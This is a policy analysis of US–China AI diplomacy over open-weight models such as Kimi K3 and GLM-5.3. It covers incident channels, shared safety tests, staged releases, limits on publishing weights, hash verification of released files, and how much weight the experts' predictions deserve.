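Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest subjects to start with, because neither government wants knowledge of these weapons to spread. Hacking is more sensitive, given American complaints about Chinese break-ins. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing to help make biological weapons. But anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals, so testers would also have to compare the information that models can provide, which matters more.

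Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries can warn each other about AI incidents, each government must require large AI companies to report serious ones. The governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

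Requiring only developers to report would miss much of what happens with open models, because developers can't see how people use them. Hosting sites, cloud companies and victims would have to report too. Tse and colleagues also suggest monitoring the modified versions that people post publicly. If someone posted on Hugging Face a version of Kimi K3 retrained to write ransomware, Washington could ask the site to remove it and tell Beijing to look for copies on the Chinese site ModelScope.

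### Tests that both countries accept

Under common tests, Beijing would have to bar, or at least delay, the publication of models that fail. The October draft on model exports does not make publication depend on a safety test. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body write standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors certify models that meet them. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

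The United States would have to change its own practice first. Tech Policy Press reports that the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned for them. Unless that changes, Washington would be asking Moonshot to take tests that it doesn't ask Meta to take.

In return, Chinese developers could get secure access to American customers. Amazon's cloud already pays Z.ai a share of its revenue from GLM-5.3, according to Global Times' *China-US co-op promising in tech, risk management*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making market access depend on safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from.

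A thorough test requires access to the model's weights. Testers who only send a model questions get a minimum estimate of what it can do. Tse and colleagues say testers have to retrain or edit the model as an attacker would to estimate the most that a hostile user could get out of it. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the design or the tools a model can use.

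But under the October draft, a Chinese company that sent an American auditor the unpublished weights of a model with more than two trillion parameters would be exporting technology, probably under an ordinary licence. Chinese auditors would therefore have to do the audits in China, and Washington would have to trust their results. An opinion article in the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) proposed that the two countries recognise each other's AI standards, which would be a step towards that trust.

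### Delays and limits

Z.ai has already released one model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. An agreement could require this order for models above a given level of ability. For example, the Commerce Ministry could grant its automatic licence only thirty days after the testers receive the weights.

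A delay would apply after a model is trained, when American chip controls no longer help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that those controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it already has. The main weakness of a delay is that it only postpones the release. The rule also has to specify who can extend the delay if testers find something alarming on the twentieth day.

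A shared limit would answer that question by keeping a model's weights closed. The idea already has some support in China. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models can be released openly, yellow ones need a staged or restricted release, and developers suspend publication of red ones. Staff at Z.ai, one of China's leading open developers, helped write the framework, so people there accept in principle that some weights should stay private. However, the framework is voluntary, and developers judge their own models.

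The Chinese scholar Huang Li wants the government to decide which models' weights can be published. Cheung and Wang report that Huang's proposed list of banned releases includes models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, and any model whose published weights could be used to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second category would cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and probably many small coding models. A workable limit would have to specify how many flaws a model can find, how serious they are, and how much human help it needs to find them.

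China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a rule could still work because so few companies develop frontier models. It names three American laboratories and six Chinese ones. But it leaves out Tencent and Xiaomi, and one capable developer not bound by the rule would be enough to defeat it.

Some Americans instead want more open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to protect American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. People who want more open models may therefore accept tests, even if they would oppose a limit.

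### Should the two sides bargain at all?

Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology in the Biden administration, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that somewhat constrain China's AI development and place modest constraints on the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree and want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know, with neither side making its measures depend on the other's. They also reject exchanging chips for limits on open models, and think pressing China to restrict these models would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

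They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. Each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of these weapons, regardless of what the other promised, and the leaders negotiated only when and how to announce it. A measure that each country has its own reasons to take is less likely to collapse when relations worsen.

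But under parallel action, each government mostly does what it already wanted to do, whereas China adopted its fentanyl rules as part of bargains. Parallel action is the better choice for sharing test methods, because both sides gain and neither gives up much. If Washington wants China to delay or withhold a model that Beijing would otherwise allow, it will probably have to offer something in return.

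### Are open weights easy to verify?

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper argue that open models are a good subject for an agreement between two countries that don't trust each other, because researchers anywhere can inspect a published model and check whether it meets a standard. They propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, then setting shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later red lines for closed models.

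Their claim holds for the published file. American testers can retrain Kimi K3, measure how well it hacks and publish their results. Chinese testers can then repeat the work on the same file, and neither group needs Moonshot's permission. No foreign government can examine a closed model as thoroughly without the developer's help.

The weights show much less about what happened before publication. Nobody can tell from K3's weights how long Moonshot tested the model. Outsiders could expose a false result by repeating the test, but finding a model harmless would not prove that its developer had tested it.

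Outsiders could, however, check that the tested model and the published one are the same. The developer would give the testers a hash, a short code calculated from the model file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. After publication, anyone could calculate the hash of the published file and compare it with the one the testers received.

A limit would be harder to check than a test, because foreign researchers could not inspect a model that stays closed. They would not know how capable it was or who had privately received it.

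Testers can also disagree about a model they all have. Suppose an agreement blocks any model that breaks into a simulated network in more than one attempt in ten. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time, twice the limit, should fail. If testers make ten independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds no more than once, and so passes, is

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38

With 100 attempts, its chance of passing falls below 1 percent. UK AISI estimated that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 attempts would cost $4,600. The two governments could easily afford that, but before a model was tested they would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed.

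Open weights are unusually easy to check after release. But an agreement that relied on what developers do before release would need inspectors or trust, much as an agreement on closed models would.

### What specialists expect

Specialists who commented before the Shenzhen summit expected little from it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she expected no major breakthroughs, though a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. McGuire said September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

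Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, recommended low but not zero expectations because the United States and China differ in priorities, politics and business models. The difference in business models is important because a limit on open weights would mainly affect Chinese companies.

Asia Society expects a process lasting at least one to two years. It predicts expert channels for evaluating models, with political oversight and a few narrow measures on risks such as hacking and biological misuse, rather than a single treaty or a purely technical exchange. It gives no probability, but whether such arrangements exist should be clear by mid-2028.

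Other specialists value the talks for reasons largely unrelated to Chinese rules. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side's actions clearer to the other. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going".

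Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less.

Chinese specialists disagree about how dangerous it is to publish model weights. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worries that neither developers nor regulators can track a model once it is public, but also describes open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China and because the United States already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a national scale, but less convincing for a gang attacking one hospital, because such an attack might need little computing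 power.

Chen Jing, a research fellow at a Chinese society that studies technology trends, would leave much of the work to companies. He told Global Times that commercial interests make cooperation more resilient to politics, and that patent licences and deals with foreign cloud platforms can go ahead without government negotiations. Such deals would give Chinese developers more to lose from an American ban, but wouldn't alone require anyone to test a model.

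### Suspicion on both sides

Several of these writers think each government sees the other's safety arguments as an attempt to gain an advantage. Loke and Casper warn that both may be tempted to use safety standards against each other. The Trivium China Podcast summary describes a new Chinese argument that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice and a sign that Washington wants technological dominance. A Chinese official who accepts this argument will probably view a request to withhold weights the same way.

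Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Several wanted tighter export controls first, but none had a clear answer. Without a number, Beijing can't know what would satisfy the Americans, and the Americans can postpone any limit on their own models until their lead is bigger.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks a serious incident might break this deadlock, but she also expects that Beijing would then share less. If it did, Washington would get part of what it wanted but would not learn what had gone wrong, so it might not know whether American systems had the same weakness.

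### Researchers' own meetings

Chinese and Western researchers also meet without their governments. Concordia AI held a workshop on open-weight risks in Paris in 2026 and another with the research organisation FAR.AI at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Participants in both workshops contributed to the framework by Tse and colleagues. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the proposal in The Wire China, also commented on the framework.

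Some of the framework's ideas match what Z.ai does, but the company may have influenced the framework rather than the other way around, since the framework cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. The framework's link with official policy is even weaker. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice on open-source communities, but this doesn't show that they influenced the committee. The framework also recommends testing models for danger, which the thresholds for large models in the Commerce Ministry's draft do not do.

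### How much these opinions are worth

Nobody has reported that any of the specialists quoted here took part in the 2026 talks, and they work mostly from public statements and news reports. The agreement among them also looks broader than it is, because the views of one consultant, Triolo, appear in the VOA report, the Asia Society analysis and both of MacCarthy's articles. Chinese analysts quoted in state media have little freedom to contradict official policy.

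The specialists' predictions have a mixed record. MacCarthy wrote on 14 July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 13 days later, and in October the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open releases. Cheung and Wang report that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly. As far as the public record shows, Sisson was right to expect no breakthrough in November, but this was a fairly safe prediction because most rounds of US–China talks end without one.

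The specialists are more useful on matters that others can check. Triolo's point that an incident channel needs domestic reporting rules follows from how such a channel works, and Asia Society's account of which agencies can test models rests largely on those agencies' known powers. Neither requires inside knowledge of the talks. Predictions about what Xi would accept, or what Trump would offer him, deserve much less weight.
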